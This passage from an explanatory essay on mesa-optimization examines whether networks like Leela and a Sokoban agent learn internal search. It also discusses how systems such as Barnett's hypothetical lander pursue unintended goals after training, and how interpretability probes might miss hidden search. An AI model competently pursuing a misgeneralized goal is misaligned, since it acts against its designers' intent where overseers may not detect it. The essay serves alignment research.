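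The evidence from game-playing networks is closer to Shah's expectation. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a retargetable search. In the Sokoban network, researchers can change the route and probably the destination, but there is no known place to insert a different kind of goal. However, both networks were trained on a single game with a single aim, so training put little pressure on them to keep the goal separate from the method.

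### Failures that need no search

A network can also pursue the wrong goal without searching. Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical agent that learns to land a spacecraft. A pair of flags is meant to identify the landing pad, but in training the pad is also always red. The agent learns one fixed thruster setting for when red ground is to its left, another for when it is to its right, and a third for when it is directly below. If the pad is later blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent makes a controlled landing in the crater.

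This agent meets none of the conditions in the definition. It considers no alternatives, scores nothing, and contains no objective, only a set of rules. Barnett argues that such an agent could become very capable if its rules called on powerful subroutines, for instance to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of those subroutines might search, but any fault would lie in the rules that decide when to use them.

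Hubinger replied in the comments that Barnett was describing an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, which fits the original framework. He accepted that simple agents like the lander can fail this way. But he thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization, though he was "pretty uncertain" about it.

Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, who does as instructed. One can invent an objective that this person is maximizing, but it only restates the instruction, so a tool that looks for an objective inside a network would find nothing useful in such an agent. Hubinger thought a fixed set of rules would be easy enough to interpret. He was more worried about an agent whose objective keeps changing as a result of its own optimization, as seems to happen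 in people.

Barnett and Hubinger agree that an agent can be competent and misdirected without searching, but disagree about how capable such an agent can become. Leela partly supports Barnett, since much of its strength in ordinary positions seems to come from judgement without much look-ahead. But it acquired that judgement by training intensively on one game, whereas Hubinger is concerned about systems that stay capable in situations unlike their training.

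Several people have proposed dropping the requirement that a mesa-optimizer perform search. In the comments on Barnett's earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*, one person wanted to keep talking about goals without assuming optimization, and another suggested defining a mesa-optimizer by the intentional stance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure by behaviour, without the structural assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues, and gives examples from trained systems. Under this approach, even a greedy rollout can be dangerous if its moves together lead skilfully to an unintended result.

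In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process can try many candidates and evaluate each one. A control process gets only one attempt and steers by reacting to what happens. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, without comparing possible outcomes. Demski considers both concepts meaningful and notes that Hubinger and colleagues defined mesa-optimizers to include selection and exclude control.

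A trained network that steers towards a goal without comparing options is therefore sometimes called a mesa-controller. It can still have an explicit objective. A rocket's guidance program, for example, may store its destination and compute a correction from its current error without considering a second flight path. It has an explicit objective, which looks like the hardest condition to establish in Leela, but fails the two conditions that a tree search would satisfy. If the main worry is a wrong goal inside a capable system, that worry applies to the rocket's stored destination whether or not the program also searches.

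### Whether training favours a search

The expectation that networks will learn to search rests partly on compression. A program that can solve any maze is much shorter than a list of every turn in every maze, so a training process biased toward short descriptions should favor search. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that this leaves out the computation needed to run the program. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network that has a fixed amount of computation, which the post supposes is about 50 sequential steps. A network that uses some of these steps to try out alternatives has fewer left for improving its immediate judgement. Hubinger and colleagues had made a related point, that penalties on running time should discourage mesa-optimizers and that memory which persists between steps should encourage them.

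The argument covers only search inside the network, which is narrower than its title may suggest. It does not rule out that training might produce control or other goal-directed behaviour.

Much of the discussion under the post was about the meaning of "search". The post counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning one. A commenter objected that this describes only the crudest kind of search. The commenter defined search as anything that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and said that people do this while spending most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. The post's author replied that this definition would include even Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method that solves a set of linear equations directly.

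The same discussion covered AlphaZero, whose methods Leela follows. The author expected that AlphaZero's policy network does not search when used alone, but might fail in similar ways to a system that does, because it learned to imitate a search. Another commenter thought this policy network was probably the current system that most clearly searches. Later chess experiments partly support both views. In them, represented future moves influenced the present one, as the commenter would expect, but there were few signs that the network evaluates many candidates, which fits the author's view.

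Reasoning language models can write at length before they answer, so the limit of a single pass no longer restricts how many options they consider. The models Chen and colleagues studied did search this way, although mostly only one move deep. The fixed-budget argument still applies to the computation inside each pass, but it is a weak reason to expect that the whole system will not search.

### Searches that look unlike a tree

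A network might also search over something other than lines of play. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often search over constraints. A chess player threatened with mate can consider only ways to stop it, such as blocking the file or capturing the rook, and so rule out many lines at once without following any of them.

A network that worked like this could compare several defences and then represent only the line that follows from the best one. Probes for the third move would find one line, and tests for a second line would find nothing, because the alternatives never existed as lines. NicholasKees and janus make the general point that an experiment meant to test whether a network proposes candidates may fail because it only tests whether the network proposes them in a format the method can detect.

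They also suspect that the most worrying kind of search would be general-purpose, with its target given as an input instead of built in. Even a system with a single overall target might develop this kind of search, because breaking a problem into parts gives each part its own target. By this criterion, whether one mechanism serves many targets matters more than how many lines a network's activations represent. Researchers have not tested whether Leela has such a mechanism. In the Sokoban network, the same kernels extend routes from every box and to every target, so the mechanism is reusable, but only for one kind of problem.

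### Two mistaken inferences

A single represented line is not enough to infer a mesa-optimizer, because a greedy rollout also produces one and satisfies none of the conditions for mesa-optimization. The further experiments on Leela weaken the case for a pure rollout, but they have not shown that Leela chooses among lines using an internally represented objective. Finding a full tree would not be enough either, since its scores could come from a collection of chess heuristics.

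Inferring safety from the absence of a visible tree would be just as mistaken. A search can leave no visible tree if it keeps only its best line or works on threats and constraints. A network that doesn't search can still act on a wrong goal in new situations, as Barnett's lander does. Failing to find a tree in Leela is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with a badly learned goal.

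Jenner calls his own results on look-ahead in Leela "only mildly useful for AI safety", mainly because the usual reasons to care about learned search apply to a general-purpose search with a compact objective, which he never expected to find in Leela. He told Filan that his team chose its definition of look-ahead because they could show that the network did it, rather than deriving the definition from a careful account of the danger. He had hoped for a general method to determine whether a model plans internally and where in the network it does so. He suspects that planning in a language model would look quite different from planning in Leela, and that finding it would be much harder but closer to what matters for safety.
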